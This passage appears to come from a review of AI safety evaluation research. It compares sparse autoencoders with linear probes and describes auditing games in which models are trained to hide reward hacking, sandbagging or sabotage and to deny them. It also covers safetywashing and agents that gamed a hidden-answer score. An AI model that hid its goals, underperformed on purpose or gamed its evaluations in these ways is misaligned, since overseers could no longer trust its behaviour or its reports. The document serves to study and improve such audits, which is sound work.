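The 113 datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether autoencoders would help someone who already had the usual methods. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers scored each probe by its *AUC*, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

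They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods, picks the one that does best on validation examples and then uses it on new ones. They then repeated the procedure with autoencoder probes added to the choices. Choosing on validation examples matters because if researchers try dozens of autoencoders and report whichever does best on the final test, the winner can look better than the baseline by luck alone.

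With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the final test fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit here, so they made the tasks harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the examples, and flipped up to half of the labels. Autoencoders gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions.

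They also tried eight tasks on which the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. Ordinary probes again did better than autoencoder probes, which is evidence against the idea that a probe built from a few features would handle unfamiliar data better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". Of the eight features in the autoencoder probe, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects and materials from scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the altered examples by 0.024. Autoencoders have a real but small advantage here, because an ordinary probe has no list of named parts to prune.

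The team's post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that autoencoders showed promising results several times, but these disappeared when the researchers improved the baseline. A similar pattern occurs when jailbreaks are compared with a single unmodified request.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some examples were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

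The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers suspected that their autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap.

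An ordinary linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations did worse on the unfamiliar examples than one trained on the originals. The part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to rebuild can therefore contain information a detector needs.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by showing the researchers that harmful and harmless examples in the training data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team removed those differences before the main comparison, which slightly favoured the ordinary probe because it might otherwise have learned them. But Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the problem without autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for faults in datasets.

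Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. One experiment would have been too little evidence for this decision, but other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The few successes mostly involved narrow tasks or simple concepts. The team still expected autoencoders to help researchers explore unexplained failures.

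By the end of 2025, the change had become a wider policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from the team, recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probing, and designing new ones only if those fail. Both it and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argue for tying research to measurable tasks. Nanda, who runs the team, called himself "a big convert to probes" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

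A linear probe also reads a model's internals, so its success is a success for interpretability in a broad sense. In Anthropic's 2026 bounties, the safeguard that needed the least compute used a probe as its first check. Probes outperformed a more ambitious method in these experiments, one that tries to break an activation down into all of its concepts before anyone chooses which to look for.

### Steering and a partial rebuttal

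Linear probes do not win at everything. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluent English, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The *harmonic mean* combines the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so an essay that mentions baseball in every sentence but doesn't answer the question scores zero.

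Prompting averaged 0.894, autoencoders 0.165 and the directions found by linear probes 0.098. The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the autoencoders' answers got a zero on at least one criterion. For prompting, that share was between 11% and 55%.

The probe's poor result shows that detecting a concept and producing it are different tasks. A probe's weights can reflect any difference between the two groups of examples, and some weights may only cancel out noise. Moving an activation in the direction of those weights therefore doesn't necessarily add the concept.

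The autoencoder's result depended partly on its labels. If a feature labelled "baseball" really represents team sports in general, steering with it will score badly even if the feature works well. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would help. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, and looked for features that fired often on posts with one tag and rarely on other posts. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

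On several forums, the autoencoders then scored about as well as the benchmark's published figure for LoRA, a low-compute method of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights. The researchers developed the method mostly on one layer of the model, and it also worked on another layer that they had kept out of development. This is the clearest recent evidence that the 2025 comparison understated what autoencoders can do.

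It is less clear that they matched LoRA. LoRA's published score was measured on different concepts. The forum tags seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them, so LoRA might have too. The researchers also selected features that had good matches, whereas someone who wants to steer a model towards a particular concept needs a feature for that concept. Prompting remained ahead overall, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

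Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting is hard to beat, since developers train models to follow prompts. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it more useful for research than for products. O’Brien, Majercak and colleagues had already found such damage in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Strengthening features linked to refusal made a model harder to jailbreak but less capable in general.

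Steering can still test whether a feature's label is right, which prompting can't. If strengthening a feature labeled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the feature affects what the model writes, and its label is more than a coincidence in one set of texts. When Jørgensen and Hansen rated answers only on whether they included the concept, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed. Many of the labels were therefore right, even though prompting produced better answers overall.

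### What a labelled task can show

Researchers disagree about how much these results matter. Smith and colleagues argue that if autoencoders will eventually help with ambitious problems, such as recognising deception, they should already make something new possible. They also argue that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task where they beat the baselines. On this view, interesting features do not show that a tool is useful if it loses to a linear probe.

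*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability research by practical tasks. It describes the older programme as a slow bet that understanding neural networks will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. A test with a chosen metric cannot reward those unforeseen benefits.

The objection is strongest where nobody has labels. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone must first suspect that harmful intent matters and collect examples of it. An autoencoder builds its dictionary without labels, so a researcher can look through the features that fire on a strange answer and find a concept she had not thought of. The most dangerous property of a future model may be one that nobody has named. Every task in the probing and steering comparisons began with a known concept, so the methods that need labels had labels they would lack for an unnamed property. Karvonen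 and colleagues concede that their labelled tests examine only a fraction of each autoencoder's features.

But an autoencoder can reveal an unexpected concept only if its dictionary contains it. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial experiment, three of the four designs found less than a tenth of the true features, and almost all the features they found were common. An unforeseen danger is more likely to be rare. The known discoveries are also modest, like the brackets in Google DeepMind's data, and researchers might have made them with simpler methods. People could also use the possibility of future discoveries to excuse any number of failed tests.

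The two sides also disagree about what it means when an autoencoder does worse than a linear probe. A linear probe shows that an activation contains enough information to recognise harmful intent, but the model may never use that information as a single concept, and the probe may be combining dozens of smaller ones. An autoencoder that listed the smaller concepts correctly would then describe the model better than the probe but detect harmful intent less well. Smith and colleagues accept that this may have happened in their experiment. They still count the result against autoencoders, because a tool that describes the model correctly but can't detect harmful intent is the wrong one for a developer who needs to detect it.

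For monitoring a known danger, the evidence favours linear probes, which need less compute than autoencoders and have usually been more accurate. It is still unclear whether autoencoders are better at finding unknown dangers, and more labelled datasets can't settle that question. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows for curiosity-driven exploration, but recommends limiting the time spent on it and then checking the findings on a measurable task. A more direct test would be to hide something in a model and compare how often investigators find it with and without autoencoders.

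## Audits of models with planted hidden goals

In an *auditing game*, one team plants a hidden goal or behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. The second team doesn't know in advance which concept to look for, unlike the researchers who tested probes and steering, so its situation is closer to that of a developer checking whether anything is wrong with a new model.

### Where the answer key comes from

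One team, usually called the red team, trains a model to show a chosen behaviour, such as flattering the user. It then usually trains the model to deny the behaviour, because otherwise the investigators could find it just by asking. The investigators, or blue team, receive the model, some tools and a time limit. At the end they write down what they think the red team planted, and a judge compares their answer with the actual behaviour.

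The red team knows which behaviour it planted, so interpretability researchers can check their findings against a known answer, which they otherwise lack. However, this answer covers only the planted behaviour, and the model may already have had other faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) warn in *AuditBench* that investigators may report these other faults, which makes it harder to judge whether an audit has succeeded. The known answer also doesn't describe how the network produces the behaviour, so a team can succeed by identifying the behaviour even if its account of the mechanism is wrong.

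### Four teams and a model that pleased its grader

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted a goal that could plausibly arise by accident. Developers often train a chatbot against a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate each answer. The chatbot may learn to exploit the reward model's biases, which is a form of reward hacking.

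Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which also describes how the original was trained. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. They then trained it to exploit the biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to resist questions about why it did so. They left a few biases out of the second stage to test whether the model had learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model or only a list of odd habits. A model with the general aim should exploit the omitted biases too, and the rebuilt model did.

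Three of the four human teams found the hidden goal, but with so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

Marks and colleagues also prompted the model to write text outside its usual role as the assistant, and measured how often the samples revealed something about its biases. The rate was 1.2% when the model wrote the user's next message and 11.4% when it continued a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. Even 1.2% may be enough for an auditor who draws hundreds of samples, although she would have to recognise the revealing ones. Neither method worked on the rebuilt model after it was trained not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues drew only 100 samples with each method, which is enough to rule out a rate as high as 11.4%, but a true rate of 1.2% could easily have produced no revealing samples.

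They had more success with a sparse autoencoder. One of the 20 most active features fired where the model exploited a bias, such as when it recommended a film or gave a country's population in brackets. The same feature fired on the documents that had taught the model about the biases. The match is striking, but the researchers already knew the answer when they looked. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mostly to technical and scientific text, so an investigator who relied on its usual meaning might have overlooked it. The researchers are unsure whether it would have helped a team. Marks and colleagues had used an autoencoder trained on the planted documents, an advantage an outside auditor would probably not have.

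### Replacing the human teams

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can repeat an audit from scratch as often as researchers like. A single agent solved the Marks game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

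Pooling helps partly because it gives the auditor more attempts. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one would find it about 75% of the time. But someone would then have to pick the right finding out of ten reports, most of them wrong. The researchers also used this game while developing the agents, so both rates may overstate how well the agents would do on an unfamiliar model.

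Winning depended mainly on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. Another of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. One reader of the post objected that the agents had missed the more dangerous behaviours, such as deliberately poor work on research. Counting the behaviours found, like counting jailbreaks, does not measure how severe they are.

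For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of models. They chose 14 behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models either on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest, giving 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). Before this last step, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. They report that the stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

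The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models in Zhu and colleagues' jailbreak tests. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name up to ten candidate behaviours, and another language model judged whether any matched the planted one. The investigator audited every model 16 times in each set-up, which gave 896 audits per set-up.

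The *solve rate* is the share of audits in which the investigator names the planted behaviour. The value of a tool is the difference it makes:

gain from a tool = solve rate with chat and the tool − solve rate with chat alone

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Solve rate, per cent | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | – |
| Raw text completion, with a helper | 58.0 | 22.5 |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2 | 17.7 |
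| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6 | 16.1 |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0 | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 | −4.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 | −13.2 |

*Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. In raw text completion, the agent gives the model text with no indication that it is part of a conversation. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results at once.

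The helper made a large difference because the agent used the plain tools badly. In two thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have chosen anyway. The way the agent used the plain tools therefore explains their failure to help at least as much as the tools themselves do, and a more capable agent might do better with them.

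### Reading internals or asking questions

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that read or alter a model's activations. On the easiest models (those trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession), the five tools had an average solve rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Steering towards honesty did 11 points worse than chat, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Most of their gain came from a type of steering that makes the model more inclined to confess, and from *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average.

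That is a real benefit, but raw text completion with a helper solved 86.6% of the audits on the same models. On the conversation-trained models with weaker concealment, tools that use internals made almost no difference. With stronger concealment, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. Each chat baseline comes from 224 audits and could be off by up to about six points, so these losses may be due to chance.

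An average can also hide how well a tool detects a particular behaviour. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expressed only when specific laws came up. On one of the easiest models, the agent with chat alone identified this behaviour in one of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracles and in 15 when prefilling with a helper.

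This example also shows that a tool's gain depends on what the auditor already has. The autoencoder added seven successes to chat, but could have added at most one to prefilling with a helper. AuditBench measures each tool as an addition to chat, so the gains from different tools can't be added together. A developer deciding whether to pay for interpretability would want to know how many audits fail when the auditor has every good conversational tool but no interpretability tools, which requires a different experiment.

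*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), compares the two kinds of tool in a test that leaves less room for an agent's mistakes. The researchers trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another obeyed encoded instructions, and a third tailored its advice to a user of one gender. The researchers then told a smaller language model what kind of secret to expect, gave it the output of one tool, and had it guess the secret.

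When the question asked for the secret directly, prefilling the model's response and having it write the user's side of the conversation revealed the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. Reading the model's internals also helped in these two cases, but less. A plausible explanation from Cywiński and colleagues is that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, which leaves little in its activations to read. None of the tools did well on the secret word.

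A useful control was to apply the same tools to models that had never learned the secrets. With these models, the guesses got no better or got worse, except that the original model could already partly decode the instructions. So the tools were mostly picking up the planted secrets rather than just supplying suggestive words.

Conversational tools have done better in these tests so far than tools that use a model's internals, but they exploit weaknesses in how researchers trained the models to hide their goals. A model trained to deny a secret as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as a user, and developers could train against this too, as the rebuilt Marks model shows. Tools that use internals may avoid this problem if a model has to represent a goal in order to act on it, however well it controls what it writes. AuditBench gives little support for this yet, since those tools also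 lost their advantage on the models that hid their goals best.

### What a solve rate leaves out

Every AuditBench model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, and the investigator may make up to ten guesses about which it is. An auditor who somehow had the list could name the same ten behaviours every time and solve 71% of the audits without looking at any model, because wrong guesses carry no penalty.

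In real use, many models may have no hidden goal, and an auditor who raises the alarm about all of them is no help to anyone. Let *b* be the share of models that have a hidden goal. The true and false positive rates have the same meaning as for a judge of jailbreaks, so

share of alarms that are correct = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*))

If 5% of models are bad, and an auditor catches 90% of them but also flags 30% of the clean ones, only 14% of the alarms will be correct. Reducing the share of clean models flagged to 2% would raise that to 70%, with no change in the solve rate.

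In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability, for example by doing badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills. These two models did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were clean, meaning they did as well as they could, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, and disguised the third, a small model, as a larger one.

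To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to every other model, and explain its reasons clearly. In the first phase, it could read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. In the second, it could also train the models.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed, person-hours | 160 | 80 |
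| Sandbagging models flagged | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Clean models flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The solve rate on the guilty models is 50% in both phases, so it doesn't reflect the one improvement, which was fewer false alarms, or show that the team caught a different model each time. After the first phase, the team was confident that only one of the five models should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

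Probing activations for deception worked better than reading transcripts and would have somewhat improved the team's predictions, but the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. The probes also gave false alarms on the double negatives, as the red team had hoped. Training a model on one correct answer from a test restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the clean models too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and few models, so they do not claim to have measured how often such audits fail.

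Anthropic also tested one of its agents on models with no planted behaviour. The agent was given the name of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This is easier than an open-ended audit because the agent knows what to look for.

Researchers could also score auditors by their time to solve, but failed audits have no solve time to include in the average. Suppose auditors with one toolkit solve two easy audits out of ten in an hour each. With another toolkit, they solve the same two just as fast and six harder ones in eight hours each. The better toolkit looks slower because its average time is 6.25 hours instead of 1 hour. It is safer to report the share of audits solved with each toolkit within a fixed limit, such as one hour or ten hours.

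### Are planted goals too easy to find?

The main objection to auditing games is that a goal planted by brief training may stand out in ways that a goal from ordinary training would not. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who found that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An investigator can then succeed by finding traces of the training.

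Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft. Their secret-word and gender models had learned from only a few hundred examples, all about the secret, and tools that read the models' internals did very well on the secret word. When the researchers added ten unrelated examples for every relevant one, most of that success disappeared, which showed that the earlier draft had overstated how well interpretability worked.

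Defenders of the method reply that researchers can make the game harder and measure by how much. AuditBench supports this. Averaged over all tools, the solve rate was 51.3% on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had been trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, so a tool that does very well on easy models may help very little on hard ones. But these results don't show how hard a naturally misaligned model would be to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that they don't know which of their models most resembles one, and recommend testing tools on many kinds.

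Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, try to measure realism directly. ("Model organism" is the field's name for a model with a planted behaviour, by analogy with laboratory animals.) They compare each altered model with the original in several ways:

- how well it answers exam questions and chats;
- whether a judge can tell its written reasoning from the original's, where 50% accuracy means that the judge can't;
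- whether the average change in its activations, measured on unrelated text, points to the planted behaviour.

They applied these checks to 80 small published models that hid a rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models kept about 86% of the original's chat score but only 47% on naturalness of reasoning. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules again with a gentler training method. The models that regained the most general ability were also the ones on which the *logit lens* improved most. (This tool reads off the words that a model seems to favour partway through its computation.)

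Here the unrealistic models made an interpretability tool look worse than it should, which runs against the usual objection. In another set of 19 models, the logit lens also did better on models with higher exam scores (a correlation of 0.76). But these models also differed in their planted behaviours and training methods, so lost ability may not explain the tool's worse results.

Wang and colleagues suggest blending the altered model with the original:

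weights of the blend = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × altered weights

The planted behaviour is at full strength when *q* = 1 and absent when *q* = 0. Values in between give a more natural model but weaken the behaviour, so *q* must be high enough to leave something to detect. The researchers also advise against routinely mixing in ordinary chat, which in their tests could damage a model's conversation and reasoning. Cywiński and colleagues, however, added unrelated chat to remove a different flaw, so there may be no single way to make a realistic model.

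Planted goals could also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that began to underperform deliberately without such training might write out its plan, which an auditor could read. The solve rate on planted goals could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on natural goals, so it cannot be used to estimate that rate. The planted-goal rate is better evidence for comparing tools, if the comparison holds for both easy and hard models.

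### Audits before release

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe how they tested it. For the system cards of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic used automated auditing agents to look for behaviours such as scheming and self-preservation. One agent found a tendency in Claude 4 that the card calls a "spiritual bliss" state. This shows that auditors can discover behaviour nobody planted, but without a list of what there was to find, researchers can't tell how much the auditors missed.

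In January 2026, Anthropic blind-tested a lighter version of its pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two clean models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

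The auditor classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one and each clean model a probability below 50%. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation, though five models is a very small sample. The clean models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the task harder.

The agent alone would have caught only one of the three models and cleared the other two. It had recorded clear sabotage by those two and almost always noted it when describing individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it averaged thousands of scores and wrote its overall summary. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

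Anthropic has cited its pre-release audits as evidence that its current models are unlikely to sabotage the company. The blind test supports that claim for sabotage that a model does not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit, and one saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor also worked from transcripts of behaviour, so his success is not evidence that reading a model's internals would expose a saboteur that hid its plans.

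## How capability, optimisation and test awareness change the scores

A model's safety score can improve for at least three reasons other than the model becoming safer. The model may have become more capable in general, someone may have optimised the score itself, or the model may behave better because it recognises the test.

### Correlating safety with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how many safety benchmarks mainly measure general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU, and rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then looked for the weighted sum of the 12 scores that spread the models out the most:

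capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z*₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' scores.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. They defined every safety score so that higher meant safer. For example, the jailbreak score was the share of attacks that failed.

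| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions about stories) | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.78 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by a model | −0.43 |
| Not flattering the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −0.81 |

QuALITY and GPQA, which oversight researchers often use, correlate with general capability about as strongly as the mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university admission tests, correlate with each other. That correlation is about 0.8. Ren and colleagues found a strong correlation with capability in around half of the benchmarks they examined. They use *safetywashing* to mean presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

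The choice of formula can make a score for how well a model judges its own reliability depend heavily on the model's accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), and lower is better. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 60% confidence, while another answers 95% correctly and always states 85%. The first gets 0.24 and the second about 0.06, so the second looks much better at judging its own reliability, although its confidence is ten points too low and the first model's is exactly right. When Ren and colleagues compared chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone, the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20.

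More capable models answer more of the QuALITY questions correctly, but this is less damaging to oversight research than it looks. An experiment on debate compares two protocols with the same models, so the models' ability cannot explain the difference. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model fixed, but they expect this norm to weaken once a benchmark becomes popular, as they say happened in earlier research on image classifiers.

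### Later tests on newer models

The models in the 2024 study are now old. The study also included only 26 models, so the correlation of −0.31 for human-written jailbreaks is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.1.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlations between benchmark scores can mislead when few models are tested. The researchers ran up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. Among the first seven models, those that did better at refusing or failing harmful tasks seemed to do worse at recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

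In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks for the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to get worse scores. These patterns held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

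One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

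They also found that two benchmarks tended to rank models alike if a language model graded both. When they separated these benchmarks from all others, a shared grading method predicted agreement but a shared concept did not. Some of the agreement that seems to reflect a common safety property may therefore result from the way the benchmarks are graded.

Safety may not be a single property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that three separate abilities were needed to explain the scores adequately. One was strictness about refusing, which raised scores on tests of harmful requests and lowered them on a test of harmless requests that look harmful. A developer can raise scores on the harmful-request tests just by making a model refuse more.

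*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety. The later evidence therefore supports Ren and colleagues' advice to measure the correlation for each benchmark, but it does not support a general rule about the correlation's direction.

### Which way capability pushes each yardstick

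Greater capability, in either the judge or the AI system, mostly raises judge accuracy. A more capable judge gets more answers right under any protocol, and a judge who simply trusts the AI system becomes more accurate as the system does. The exception is consultancy, where Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive AI systems made judges less accurate.

The effect of greater capability on attack success depends on whether the attacker or the target has improved. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) models the attack success rate as a function of the capability gap between the two, measured by their scores on a harder version of MMLU. It assumes that a stronger attacker never does worse than a weaker one, so the rate should rise as the attacker becomes more capable.

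Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models resist jailbreaks better. Ren and colleagues found that they resisted slightly less well. Wang and colleagues found almost no relation across 21 models (a correlation of +0.08), but across 41 models the more capable ones tended to resist modestly better (+0.34). The UK AI Security Institute's data also showed only a weak relation. Who built the model seems to matter more. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly 57% of the remaining variation in how the models ranked on jailbreaks, though the sample had only seven developers with a few models each.

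The direction is clearer when success requires the model to do something difficult. AgentHarm, one of the four agent benchmarks, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the second-lowest score on GPQA. More capable models will tend to score worse on such a test even if they refuse just as often, and here the worse score reflects a real increase in danger.

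It is not known whether interpretability scores rise or fall as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their analysis because it had no well-established benchmarks. Wang, Bau and Wallace's result for the logit lens is weak evidence that capability helps, but their models also differed in other ways. Reconstruction scores are hard to compare between models because loss recovered uses each model's own baseline and ceiling. In an auditing game, greater capability should help the investigator find more but may also help the target hide more.

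### Nine agents and one number

A score can also rise because people, or AI agents, search for whatever raises it. Some scores take little searching to raise. R-Judge, another agent benchmark, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 score of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

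Testing many methods can produce an apparent gain through luck alone. Suppose a team tests 150 equally good methods, and each measured score has a standard error of two percentage points. The highest score will be about five points too high. *Over-optimisation* means raising a score after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving, whether through this kind of luck or through methods that exploit the test.

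In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents optimise performance gap recovered, the share of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong ceiling that a method closes. The agents, nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had to train a 4-billion-parameter model using labels from a half-billion-parameter one. The trained model's main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Each agent started from a different research direction, designed and ran its own experiments, and shared its findings and code with the others. A remote server held the correct answers and returned a score for each submission.

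Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, reaching a best score of 0.23. Within five days the agents reached 0.97, nearly the full gap, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing and model access. The comparison favours the agents, because they had more working time and could invent new methods rather than just adjust known ones. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked only about 112 hours in total. Even so, luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

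The agents could submit as often as they liked, so their search gradually came to rely on the test scores. Some agents tried many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Others worked out the correct answers to the five questions they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

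Wen and colleagues had also prepared tasks in mathematics and programming, but they stopped using them for the search because the agents found too many shortcuts. In mathematics, the agents could choose the most common answer to a problem, which was often right. In programming, they grouped the solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups were usually correct. They also ran the programs, which is a sensible way to check code but bypasses the weak supervisor whose labels were the point of the experiment. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks.

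The agents' best method from the chat task carried over to mathematics and programming. Another method carried over to mathematics but not programming, because it relied on the large model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

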